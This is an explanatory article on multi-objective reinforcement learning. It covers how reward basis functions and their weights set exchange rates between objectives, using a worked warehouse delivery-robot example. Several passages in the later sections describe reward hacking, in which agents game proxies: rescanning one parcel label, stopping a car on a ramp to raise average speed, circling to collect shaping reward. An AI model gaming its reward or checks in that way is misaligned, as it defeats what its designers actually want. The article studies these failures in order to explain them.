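# Reward basis functions and their weights in multi-objective reinforcement learning: why the trade-off between long-term objectives is hard to specify in advance

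## Policies, returns and rewards with several parts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave by acting in an environment and receiving a number, the reward, after each action. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. The designer therefore specifies what earns reward and how much, rather than the behaviour itself.

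Most practical tasks have several objectives. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operators want plenty of energy, enough water for irrigation and little risk of flooding, but cannot get the best result on all three at once. The common way to combine objectives into one reward is to write a separate scoring function for each behaviour to encourage or prohibit, multiply each function by a weight, and add the results. These scoring functions are called reward basis functions, or sometimes reward features or reward terms.

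A weight changes what the agent does only by changing which behaviour gives the highest weighted sum of rewards, and that depends on the environment as well as on the weights. A designer who decides that floods matter ten times as much as irrigation, and sets the weights to match, therefore can't tell from the weights alone how the agent will trade one off against the other. This is why the trade-off between long-term objectives is hard to specify in advance.

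### One reward

Sutton and Barto (2018) describe the standard model, the Markov decision process, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the environment is in some state s, and the agent picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward. These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything from the past that affects what happens next.

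One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or (when the charge is low) go back to recharge. Searching brings in more cans than waiting but drains the battery, and a search that starts on a low charge may leave the robot stranded until somebody rescues it. Each can adds 1 to the reward and each rescue subtracts 3. So even this textbook reward has two parts, and the 3 is a weight that makes one rescue cancel three cans. Sutton and Barto stipulate that weight, which is enough for an exercise, but a company running such a robot would need a way to choose it.

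A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, either outright or with certain probabilities. The return is the total reward that the agent collects from some moment on. Often the total includes a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps after the first reward adds only about 3.5 to the return. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. When a task ends naturally, as a game or a working shift does, γ can be 1 and the return is the plain sum of the rewards. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses this undiscounted setting, as does the example below.

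Because state transitions are probabilistic, the same policy can yield different returns on different runs. Policies are therefore compared by their expected return, the average over all the runs a policy can produce. An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as that of any other policy, and solving the reinforcement learning problem means finding an optimal policy for a given reward and environment.

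A finite Markov decision process always has an optimal policy, but finding it is often impractical. In principle, one can write an equation for every state, setting its value equal to the reward from the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads, and solve all the equations together. The can-collecting robot needs only two equations, but backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving its equations would take the fastest computers of their day thousands of years. The method also requires accurate transition probabilities, which an engineer working on a real warehouse or reservoir seldom has. In practice, "solving" therefore usually means running a learning algorithm until it produces a good policy, with no guarantee that the policy is the best one.

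### Several rewards

In the textbook model, the reward is always a single number. Sutton and Barto state, as the "reward hypothesis", that everything people mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of one such number. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning keep the parts of the reward separate for longer. Their model, the multi-objective Markov decision process, has the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but after each action the agent receives a vector with one number for each objective. Each number is the score from one reward basis function.

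If the reward is a list, so is the long-run total. The return vector of a policy π lists, separately for each reward basis function, the expected (and possibly discounted) total that the policy accumulates:

V(π) = (V₁(π), V₂(π), …)

Two lists often cannot be ranked the way any two numbers can. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that one policy may have the higher entry for one objective and the lower entry for another, and that the model then provides no way to decide which policy is better.

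Some policies are still easy to compare. A policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) states this definition in terms of return vectors. A designer who prefers more of each objective has no reason to pick a dominated policy, so she can discard those without knowing anything else about her preferences. To choose among the remaining policies, she needs to know how she would trade one objective against another.

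She supplies a utility function, which turns a return vector, or the totals from a single run, into one number expressing how much she likes it. The simplest utility function multiplies each entry by a weight and adds the results, and a weighted-sum reward has this function built in. Other kinds of utility function raise their own problems. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, distinguish applying a utility function to the reward at every step, to the totals of each run, and to the averages over many runs. A weighted sum is convenient because the same policy is optimal in all three cases.

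### Scoring a fixed policy

That convenience comes from a short calculation which nearly everything later depends on. Take two reward basis functions, φ₁ and φ₂, with weights w₁ and w₂. At step t the weighted-sum reward is

w₁φ₁(t) + w₂φ₂(t).

The return of one run adds these rewards up, discounting as it goes. The weights are the same at every step, so they come out in front of the sums:

Σ γᵗ (w₁φ₁(t) + w₂φ₂(t)) = w₁ Σ γᵗφ₁(t) + w₂ Σ γᵗφ₂(t).

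Now average over all the runs that the policy π can produce. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the average of each discounted total on the right is by definition an entry of the return vector. Hence

expected weighted return of π = w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π),

and likewise for any number of objectives. The weighted return of a fixed policy is the weights times its return vector.

The return vector on the right depends on the policy and the environment but contains no weights. Once someone has measured it, they can score that policy under any weights with simple arithmetic and no further runs. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) use this fact in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. Their method stores the expected feature totals, called "successor features", of policies that an agent has already learned, and re-scores those policies whenever the weights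 change. One of their examples is a producer whose production line stays much the same while the prices of its goods change. New prices mean new weights, but the expected quantities under each known policy stay the same.

Roijers and colleagues divide the conversion of a many-part problem into an ordinary one into two steps. The designer first chooses a rule that collapses the return vector into a number, then constructs a single reward whose expected return equals that number. The derivation above shows that the second step always succeeds with a weighted sum, so the designer can get the single reward that the reward hypothesis calls for, but all the difficulty lies in choosing the weights.

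This arithmetic holds only for a fixed policy. An agent trained on new weights looks for the policy with the highest weighted return among all those available, including ones that nobody has run and whose return vectors nobody knows. Re-scoring an old policy with the new weights gives a lower bound on the weighted return of the new optimum. The old return vector does not show how much better the new optimum does or how the return on each objective changes.

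### A delivery robot

In an invented example, a robot carries parcels across a warehouse where people walk. Its shift lasts 60 steps, and it has three ways of working. The fast way takes 1 step per parcel, with a 0.02 chance of a collision on each trip. The slow way takes 2 steps, with a 0.005 chance. A detour round the outside of the building takes 3 steps and never leads to a collision. To keep the sums simple, a collision takes no time and the robot carries on afterwards.

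Each return vector contains the number of trips and the average number of collisions. On the fast way, the robot makes 60 trips and has 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 collisions on average. On the slow way, it makes 30 trips and has 30 × 0.005 = 0.15 collisions on average.

| Way of working | Steps per parcel | Chance of collision per trip | Return vector (parcels, collisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0.02 | (60, 1.2) |
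| Slow | 2 | 0.005 | (30, 0.15) |
| Detour | 3 | 0 | (20, 0) |

The second entry counts collisions, so a smaller number is better. The matching reward basis function gives −1 for each collision, so the count enters the sum with a minus sign.

All three ways are Pareto-optimal, since each row of the table has fewer parcels but also fewer collisions than the row above. A way of working that took 3 steps per parcel and had the slow way's 0.005 risk would come to (20, 0.1), and the detour would dominate it. The robot could also split its shift into 30 steps on the fast way and 30 on the slow way, and average (45, 0.675), halfway between the two. Its weighted return would also be halfway between theirs, so under a weighted-sum reward a mixture never scores higher than the better of the ways it combines. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*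 (2026) gives a consistent general result for problems scored by average cost. The attainable vectors form a shape with flat sides, and each corner is the result of a policy with no randomness.

The designer gives a reward of 1 for each parcel and a penalty of c for each collision. The parcel's reward can be fixed at 1 because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. As Shi and Knox (2026) put it in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, only the direction of the weight vector matters. Some authors prefer weights that add up to 1 and would write c = 9 as 0.1 for parcels and 0.9 for collisions, which is the same reward up to scale. With two objectives, the designer therefore has one number to choose.

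Suppose she tries c = 10. A shift on the fast way earns 60 with no collisions, 50 with one and 40 with two, and the average over many shifts is 60 − 10 × 1.2 = 48. The slow way averages 30 − 10 × 0.15 = 28.5 and the detour 20, so the fast way is the optimal policy, though it would not be for a large enough c. Whether 10 is a sensible value depends on whether she is content with an average of 1.2 collisions a shift, and she can't work out that figure from the value of c alone.

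In this warehouse she could skip the weights and pick the row she likes from the table, but only because the example has three policies and their return vectors take just a few multiplications to compute. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) studies a related real-world problem, in which a truck has to trade safety against time and energy in traffic. There, no such table exists until somebody has trained the policies. A designer who commits to weights before training is choosing between outcomes she has not seen. Roijers and colleagues argue that weighing such hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than picking from a set of actual alternatives.

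Sometimes the weights can be taken from market prices. In one of their examples, a mining company digs up several minerals, and the weight it needs for each is the market price per kilo. There is no market rate for converting collisions into parcels, so the designer has to choose c some other way, and it is not obvious what she would need to know to do so.

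## Writing wanted and unwanted behaviour as reward basis functions

By the time the designer of the delivery robot asks what c should be, she has already decided what the software will count as a delivered parcel and what it will count as a collision. These two counting rules are her reward basis functions, and c cannot change them.

A reward basis function φ takes one step of experience (the state, the action and the next state) and returns a number. The number is positive for something the designer wants to encourage, negative for something she wants to discourage, and zero when nothing relevant has happened. The designer fixes these functions before training, so only the weights in the weighted-sum reward are left to adjust.

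This form of reward comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out from somebody's behaviour which reward they are maximising. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, approximated the reward with a weighted sum of functions of the state, because state spaces can be infinite and nobody can then list a value for every state. Such a function can also compress the state. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of recording a car's average speed instead of its location at every time step. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the same form for driving, with features between 0 and 1 for such things as whether the car has just collided or is in the middle lane.

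The word "basis" is borrowed from linear algebra. The designer can express any reward that is a weighted sum of the chosen functions, and can only approximate other rewards. Abbeel and Ng's method learns a policy from an expert's demonstrations. They showed that when the reward can only be approximated, the policy does worse than the expert by an amount at most proportional to the largest error in the approximation.

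A weighted sum is linear in the weights, but the basis functions can have any shape. Shi and Knox credit Ng and Russell with the advice to put non-linearity in the functions. Suppose the robot's speed matters only when people are near. A single function can express this exactly by returning minus the speed when somebody is within two metres, and zero otherwise. Separate terms for speed and for a person being nearby cannot, because any weight on speed also applies in empty aisles.

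### Outcomes, events and graded costs

The robot's two functions are of the simplest kind. Each returns a fixed number on a step when its event happens and 0 otherwise. Many driving rewards contain the same collision term, as Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving*. They object that it penalises a gentle bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed.

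A graded penalty avoids that. One formula in the review gives a penalty of x(v² + 0.5) for a collision at speed v, so the penalty is eleven times as large at speed 4 as at speed 1 (16.5x against 1.5x). The formula squares the speed, but x multiplies the whole expression, so x is an ordinary weight. Other terms penalise the risk of a collision before one happens, with a larger penalty for a greater risk. A common one uses the time to collision, which is the number of seconds until impact if nobody changes course. When this time falls below a threshold, the penalty is its inverse. With a threshold of 4 seconds, a car 5 seconds from impact gets no penalty, one at 2 seconds gets 0.5 and one at half a second gets 2.

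The choice between rewarding good conduct and penalising bad conduct can also matter. A reward of 1 for each step without a collision gives the agent 1 more per step than a penalty of 1 for each step with a collision. Over the robot's fixed shift, this adds 60 to the return of every policy and does not change how the policies rank. But the ranking can change if the agent's behaviour affects when the run ends. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, warn that bonuses can lead an agent to prolong a run to collect more of them, while penalties can lead it to end the run as soon as possible.

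### Objectives, proxies and shaping terms

A basis function often does not measure what the designer ultimately wants. Abbeel and Ng remark that the true reward in driving is perhaps "personal happiness", which nobody knows how to write as a function of the car's state. So designers use proxies, measurable quantities that usually correlate with the objective. For instance, the robot's software observes that a scanner at the drop-off point has read a label, not that a customer has her parcel.

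A shaping term rewards behaviour that the designer expects to lead to good outcomes, so that the agent gets useful feedback long before the outcome arrives. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 publications and judged that 13 of them had shaping terms in the reward, for behaviour such as staying near the middle of the lane, overtaking, or not changing lanes. In some situations, these terms encourage bad driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

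Knox and colleagues explain why a conflict between an objective and a means to it differs from an ordinary conflict between objectives. If fuel and safety both matter to the designer, giving up a little of one for the other can leave her better off. But if she wants lane-keeping only as a means to safety, she gains nothing when the agent gives up safety for better lane-keeping.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows with a three-state example that the loss can be total. An agent waits in a common state, from which it has a small chance at each step of reaching an intermediate state. Each step in the intermediate state gives a reward of −1. From there, the agent can stay or move on to a goal state, which gives a reward of M, and then return to the common state. If M = 100 and the chance of reaching the intermediate state is 1 in 100, a full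 round lasts 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

Suppose the designer tries to encourage progress by giving a reward of 5 for each step in the intermediate state instead of −1. A full round earns 105 in 102 steps, barely more than 1 per step, whereas staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The optimal policy is therefore to stay there for ever, which loses 1 at every step under the true reward, the worst possible result. An intermediate reward below about 0.99 would have been harmless here, but that limit depends on M and on how long the agent has to wait in the common state, so the designer would have to know the environment to find it.

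Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that one kind of shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in any environment. The designer gives every state a number, its potential, and adds the change in potential to the agent's reward at each step. Suppose the robot's potential is minus its distance from the drop-off point. A step that brings it 3 metres closer adds 3 to its reward, and a step 3 metres back subtracts 3. Over a run, these changes sum to the final potential minus the starting potential, so if the designer sets the final potential to zero, every policy with the same start receives the same total from shaping. (With discounting, the new state's potential is multiplied by γ before the subtraction.) Driving in circles therefore adds no net reward. If the designer rewarded metres gained but forgot to penalise metres lost, the robot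 could collect reward by circling, a loophole that Knox and colleagues describe as common.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of addition can make a bad policy optimal in some environment. They trace several well-known shaping "bugs" to such additions.

### A penalty is a price

Suppose the designer wants the robot never to hit anyone and sets c = 100. The fast way then averages 60 − 120 = −60, the slow way 30 − 15 = 15 and the detour 20. The robot takes the detour and has no collisions, so the prohibition seems to work. Then somebody blocks the detour with pallets. The slow way becomes the best remaining option, and the robot has a collision about once every seven shifts. The reward function has not changed, but it prevented collisions only while a collision-free way of working earned the most.

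A penalty reduces the agent's reward for a collision, but the agent will still collide whenever it gets enough reward in return. A hard constraint rules out every policy that exceeds a stated limit, and the agent follows the best of those that remain. With a limit of zero collisions and the detour blocked, the robot would have to stand still, which the designer may or may not want. A penalty of 100 does not make it stand still, because the slow way still earns 15 and standing still earns nothing.

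Roy and colleagues state such limits as frequencies. Their simulated character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time and staying out of lava 99% of the time. Their algorithm adjusted the penalties during training to meet these limits. The lava limit is still weaker than the everyday meaning of "forbidden", because it allows the character to spend 1% of its time in lava.

The penalty for a collision also implies an acceptable level of risk, which the designer can calculate. If a delivery earns 1, a collision subtracts c and standing still earns 0, a trip is worth making whenever its chance of a collision is below 1/c. At c = 10, the robot would make a trip with a 9% risk rather than stand still. At c = 100, the limit is 1%.

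Knox and colleagues applied this kind of test to nine published driving rewards. In seven of them, a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes earns a higher return than a car that stays parked. The other two give the parked car a higher return than a car that is sure to crash, but they still favour driving when the risk of a crash is far too high. Even the strictest of the nine favours driving over staying parked for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was written for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

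Abouelazm and colleagues point out that penalties for lack of progress can make a reward favour a crash, because the penalties keep accumulating while a car waits behind an obstacle. If the penalty is 1 per second for waiting and 100 for a crash, which ends the run, then crashing is penalised less than any wait of more than 100 seconds. They also report that none of the publications they reviewed strictly enforces speed limits. Rewards that cover speeding penalise it according to how far the car exceeds the limit.

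A high collision penalty might teach an agent that still drives badly to stand still and never improve, because the agent would incur it so often. This is an argument for keeping the penalty low, but Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves. The agent can then practise early on, and the final policy is still trained on the reward the designer intended.

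### From a task description to reward terms

Most designers choose their reward terms informally, but Shi and Knox propose a procedure. The designer lists everything she can think of that matters in the task, then asks why each item matters, and keeps asking until the answers are things she wants for their own sake. Shi and Knox call these fundamental objectives and take the approach from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney. For each fundamental objective, the designer then looks for outcome variables, which are quantities she can measure.

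| Initial objectives | Fundamental objectives | Outcome variables |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic, avoid construction | Minimise time | Trip duration in seconds |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Minimise cost | Trip cost in dollars |
| Drive safely, drive smoothly | Minimise collisions | Peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) |
| | Minimise passenger discomfort | Passenger satisfaction score |

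Asking why a behaviour matters removes many shaping terms. For example, avoiding traffic matters only because it saves time. The last column is less convincing because it uses peak acceleration as a stand-in for collisions, and a car that brakes hard to avoid hitting a pedestrian scores badly on that measure.

The outcome variables also describe whole trips, while a basis function scores single steps. Duration is easy to convert into a penalty of 1 per second. Peak acceleration is harder, because the state has to include the highest acceleration so far so that the function can penalize each increase in it.

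Shi and Knox list remedies for variables that don't work. If an objective has no measurable proxy, the designer should break it into parts that do. If she cannot observe a proxy during training, she should use something that causes it. If an agent could game the proxy, she should add more proxies, chosen so that the agent can do well on all of them only by doing roughly what she wants.

The list of candidates is now probably too long, so a second step shortens it. The designer draws a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects, and marks the variables she needs to account for. She also gives each variable a score for how undesirable it is to select (because it is hard to measure, for example). A variable counts as covered if she selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. She wants the selection with the lowest total score that covers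 every marked variable.

Suppose passenger satisfaction depends on peak acceleration and trip duration. Surveying passengers costs 10, while measuring acceleration or duration costs 1 each. Selecting both acceleration and duration covers satisfaction at a total cost of 2. Selecting acceleration alone does not cover it, because satisfaction could still change with duration, which would not be measured.

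A selection is valid if every path from a root cause to a marked variable passes through something selected. Shi and Knox turn the task into a standard network problem, for which fast algorithms have existed for decades. Each variable becomes a pipe with a capacity equal to its cost, and each arrow becomes a pipe of unlimited capacity. The selection with the lowest total cost is then the set of pipes with the lowest total capacity whose removal stops all flow. When the graph contains a loop, as when trip time and collisions affect each other, the designer keeps only the arrow from whichever she can measure first. When she doesn't know all the costs or arrows, she can start from a selection of her own and replace high-cost variables with lower-cost causes until it fits her budget. A third step fits the weights to people's preferences.

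The paper proves that the selection is optimal for a given graph but contains no experiments. If the temperature in the car also affects passengers and the designer leaves it out of the graph, the procedure will count satisfaction as covered when it isn't. Even a correct graph shows only which variables matter, not how they combine. For example, passengers may mind hard braking much more on a long trip, and a weighted sum of acceleration and duration cannot express that without another basis function. Replacing an outcome with its causes also moves the reward back towards shaping, because the agent is rewarded for gentle acceleration whether or not anyone is comfortable.

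### Faults in the terms that weights may not repair

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot gives a reward of 1 for each scan at the drop-off point and another 1 for each signed receipt. A genuine delivery then earns 2 instead of 1, so a collision penalty of 10 has the same effect as a penalty of 5 would if she rewarded only one of the two. This double counting is harmless once she notices it, because she can halve both rewards or double the collision penalty.

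Partial overlap is worse. Knox and colleagues describe a car with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, both of which include the damage that a collision does to the car. Let H be harm to people, D the damage to the car from collisions, and W ordinary wear. The collision term scores −(H + D) and the repair term −(D + W). With weights u and v, the total is

−[uH + (u + v)D + vW].

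Suppose the designer wants damage to the car and wear to count once each, and harm to people to count fifty times. Counting wear once requires v = 1. Counting damage once then requires u = 0, so harm to people has no weight. If she sets u = 50 instead, damage counts 51 times. No pair of weights gives what she wants, but three separate terms for H, D and W do. Knox and colleagues suggest this fix.

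The exception would be if damage to the car always rose in proportion to harm to people. She could then choose u and v to get the right total, but those weights would work only while the proportion held. In an experiment in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), two terrain sensors agreed everywhere in the training world, so the designer could divide the weight between them in any way without changing the result there. In the test world, one sensor classified some cells as grass and the other classified them as the target. An agent that followed the written reward literally went to those cells instead of the real target.

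A term left out of the reward has a weight of zero, whatever the other weights are. Imagine two versions of the robot's slow way, one of which leaves parcels in front of a fire door. Both average 30 parcels and 0.15 collisions, so they get the same score, 30 − 0.15c, for every value of c. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar point with a designer who tests a robot on grass and dirt. The robot later meets lava, which its reward does not penalise, and drives straight through. In some versions of the experiment the reward has a lava feature, so a suitable weight on it would have been enough, but in others the designer would have to add the feature first.

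Leaving an objective out of the reward can do more harm than the neglect of that objective alone. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources, where a person cares about several attributes and the reward covers only some of them. An agent can then gain reward by taking resources from the attributes left out. The paper derives the exact conditions under which continued optimisation makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low for any such incomplete reward.

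*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports a milder case in a simulated epidemic. The reward covered public health and the economy but left out the political cost of restrictions. Agents with larger neural networks imposed restrictions early, before many signs of illness were visible. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the policy scored well on both terms in the reward. Shifting weight between those terms would have done little to discourage the policy, because it did badly only on the omitted political cost.

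For the same reason, changing the weights sometimes cannot stop a policy from gaming a proxy. Suppose the robot starts its shift at the drop-off point with one parcel and learns to scan the same label at every step. It registers 60 parcels and no collisions. This result, (60, 0), Pareto-dominates (60, 1.2), (30, 0.15) and (20, 0) on the written terms, so the policy scores at least as high as the others under any positive weights. The designer has to change the basis function instead, for example by counting each label only once.

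She could also follow Shi and Knox's advice and add a second proxy, such as the signed receipts. With 1 for a scan, 1 for a receipt and c = 10, repeated scanning earns 61 and the fast way earns 120 − 12 = 108, so the new term lets the weights favour the fast way. But it also brings back double counting, which Shi and Knox's selection step is meant to remove, so their two pieces of advice conflict.

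Pan and colleagues found a less obvious way to exploit a reward in simulated traffic. They wanted short commutes and little acceleration, but rewarded high average speed instead of short commutes. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slightly slowed the traffic there. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so it never finished its commute, but the average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room. A heavier penalty on acceleration would probably not have helped, since a stationary car does not accelerate.

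This was one of nine faulty rewards that the researchers tested. Four had the right terms with wrong weights, and one of those four lowered the true reward as the networks grew. The other five measured the wrong thing or measured it in too few places, and four of them lowered the true reward. The numbers are small and the researchers chose the faults themselves, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. Wrong weights also did harm in the Atari game Riverraid, where the reward penalized jerky movement too lightly. Larger networks did not make the result worse, but with longer training the true reward rose at first and then fell.

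## What a weight says, and why a sense of importance does not fix it

Once the designer of the delivery robot has fixed how the software counts parcels and collisions, she still has to choose c. Suppose she decides, after careful thought, that a collision is as bad as 25 lost parcels, so she sets c = 25. The fast way then averages 60 − 25 × 1.2 = 30, the slow way averages 30 − 25 × 0.15 = 26.25, and the detour averages 20. The robot therefore takes the fast way and averages 1.2 collisions a shift. She is horrified, because she had thought 25 was a severe penalty.

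Part of the trouble is that people use the word "weight" for three different things:

- a ranking of importance, as when safety gets a bigger number than speed because it matters more
- an exchange rate, which states how many units of one basis function make up for one unit of another
- a setting, which somebody adjusts until the agent behaves acceptably

In the weighted sum, c only sets the exchange rate between collisions and parcels. With c = 25, adding one collision and 25 parcels to a shift leaves its total unchanged. The ranking "safety first" is consistent with both c = 2 and c = 2,000, but the robot takes the fast way at 2 and the detour at 2,000. A value of c that somebody found by adjusting it also sets an exchange rate, even if nobody would defend that rate.

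Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, explain weights by how much gain on one objective makes up for a loss on another. They used data from a clinical trial to compare drugs for schizophrenia, some of which control symptoms well but make patients gain weight. The weights on the body-weight and symptom scores add up to 1. If each is 0.5, one extra point on the symptom score makes up for a point lost on the body-weight score. If the weights are 0.75 for body weight and 0.25 for symptoms, it takes three extra symptom points to make up for that loss.

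Decision analysts call such a rate a value trade-off. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines it as how much one objective must gain to compensate for a loss on another. An online summary of Keeney's book on the subject, *value focused thinking a chapter by chapter summary*, explains that saying reducing casualties is five times as important as reducing costs has no definite meaning, but saying that avoiding one casualty is as desirable as saving five million dollars does. The designer's "25 parcels per collision" is definite in this way, so if she made a mistake, it was not vagueness.

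### Units, frequency and delay

An exchange rate depends on its units. Suppose the robot's software records kilograms delivered instead of parcels, and the average parcel weighs 4 kg. The designer now needs c = 100 instead of 25 to express the same judgement. If she leaves c at 25, the penalty for a collision equals the reward for delivering only 6.25 parcels.

Lizotte and colleagues tried this with their medical data by multiplying the body-weight score by 50. The same three drugs remained optimal for some weights, and in the same order, but two were now optimal only when the weight on that score was very close to zero. This is because a trade-off that used to need a weight of 0.5 on the score now needs about 0.02. Somebody who tried a few evenly spaced weights could easily miss one of the drugs.

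In their main analysis, the researchers converted both scores to percentiles, so with equal weights, a one-percentile change in symptoms counted as much as a one-percentile change in body weight. This puts the scores on similar scales, but somebody still has to decide whether the two changes should count equally.

How often a term applies matters as much as its size. Suppose the robot is noisy on the fast way, and the designer adds a penalty of 0.1 for each noisy step. This is 250 times smaller than the collision penalty, but it applies on all 60 steps and takes 6 off the fast way's total. The total drops from 30 to 24, below the slow way's 26.25. The designer might have thought the noise penalty negligible, but it makes the robot slow down, which the collision penalty of 25 could not do. If an engineer later halves the length of a step, the noise penalty will apply twice as often, so the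 designer will have to halve its weight, but not the collision penalty's, to keep the totals the same.

Discounting changes the exchange rate between things that happen at different times. The robot's example has no discounting, but suppose the learning algorithm applies a discount factor γ at each step, and the collision penalty arrives only when a supervisor logs the incident 30 steps later. At the moment of the collision, a penalty of 25 then counts as follows:

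| Discount factor γ | Share left after 30 steps | Effective penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25 |
| 0.99 | 74% | 18.5 |
| 0.95 | 21% | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 4% | 1.1 |

With γ = 0.9, the discounted penalty for a collision is about equal to the reward for one parcel. The designer could raise c to about 590 to compensate, but that value would be right only for penalties that arrive exactly 30 steps late.

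Step length matters here too. A discount factor of 0.99 halves the value of a reward after about 69 steps. The driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined used steps from 33 milliseconds to 2 seconds long, so 69 steps could last anywhere from 2.3 seconds to more than two minutes. One of those systems used γ = 0.9 with steps of a tenth of a second. In that system, a collision penalty of 100 five seconds ahead is discounted to about 0.5, while driving at 60 km/h earns a reward of 60 on the current step alone.

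Knox and colleagues point out that researchers usually discount to help the learning algorithm, not because they care less about later harm. The agent still learns from the discounted total. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) treats delays, competing objectives and risks as parts of one problem, which a long-lived agent has to settle and then revisit as priorities change.

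### Importance over what range?

A similar problem arises in decision analysis, which helps people choose between options with several criteria. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, warns that beginners often ask people to weight criteria by how important they sound, a method it rejects as invalid. Safety then gets a very high weight even if the safest and least safe options barely differ in safety. Parnell and Trainor (2009) write that a weight depends on both importance and the range of outcomes, and that many analysts consider only importance.

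The guide recommends swing weighting instead. People judge how much the swing from the worst outcome to the best on each criterion matters compared with the swings on the other criteria. For the robot, the swings are from 20 to 60 parcels and from 1.2 collisions to none. If the designer thinks the two swings matter equally, avoiding 1.2 collisions is worth 40 parcels, and c = 40 / 1.2 ≈ 33.3. At that value, the slow way scores 25 and the other two ways score 20 each.

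Suppose a careless way of driving is added to the list, with 60 parcels and 3 collisions a shift. It is no faster than the fast way, so she would never choose it, but it widens the collision range from 1.2 to 3. If she still calls the two swings equally important, c falls to 40 / 3 ≈ 13.3, and the fast way scores 44 against the slow way's 28. To stay consistent, she would have to call the collision swing two and a half times as important as the parcel swing.

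People seldom adjust their answers that far. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects the experiments on this question. Several of them use an index that is 1 when people adjust their weights fully to a change in range and 0 when they don't adjust at all. Two studies found averages of 0.34. A third found 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when people traded one criterion off against another.

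Monat uses an example of three cars to show that partial adjustment may not be enough. The cars are priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the buyer puts 70% of the weight on price and 10% each on fuel economy, performance and style. If each criterion is scored from 0 for the worst car to 10 for the best, the cheapest car beats the most expensive by 7 points to 3 because it is $200 cheaper, although the most expensive car is clearly better on everything else. Full adjustment cuts the weight on price to about 18%, and the most expensive car wins easily. With the weights Monat gives for an index of 0.62, the level swing weighting achieved, the cheapest car still wins by 5.07 to 4.94.

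Monat concludes that analysts should let people keep their sense of importance and change the scales instead. The ends of each scale should be the best and worst values a person has experienced or can imagine, regardless of which options are available. A $200 difference then stays small on a scale that covers several thousand dollars. This is a reasonable way to accommodate how people judge importance, but the weight still depends on the range they imagine. If the robot's designer imagines shifts with 0 to 100 parcels and 0 to 5 collisions, "equally important" means c = 20. If she imagines up to 10 collisions, it means c = 10.

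Swing weighting is also harder to use in reinforcement learning because it requires knowing the best and worst attainable outcomes on each criterion. A civil servant comparing sites for a training centre can look these up, but the designer of a learning agent often doesn't know them until somebody has trained some policies.

### Was her number wrong, or her expectation?

The robot's designer named an exchange rate instead of relying on a vague sense of importance. The formula applied that rate correctly, but the result horrified her.

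One explanation is that her expectation was wrong. Switching from the fast way to the slow way prevents 1.05 collisions a shift but means 30 fewer parcels, or about 28.6 fewer for each collision prevented. If she would give up at most 25 parcels to prevent a collision, the slow way sacrifices too many by her own standard, and the robot made the choice she would have made with the same figures. She misjudged how many parcels this warehouse must give up to prevent a collision, and she could not have learned that by reflecting on how bad collisions are.

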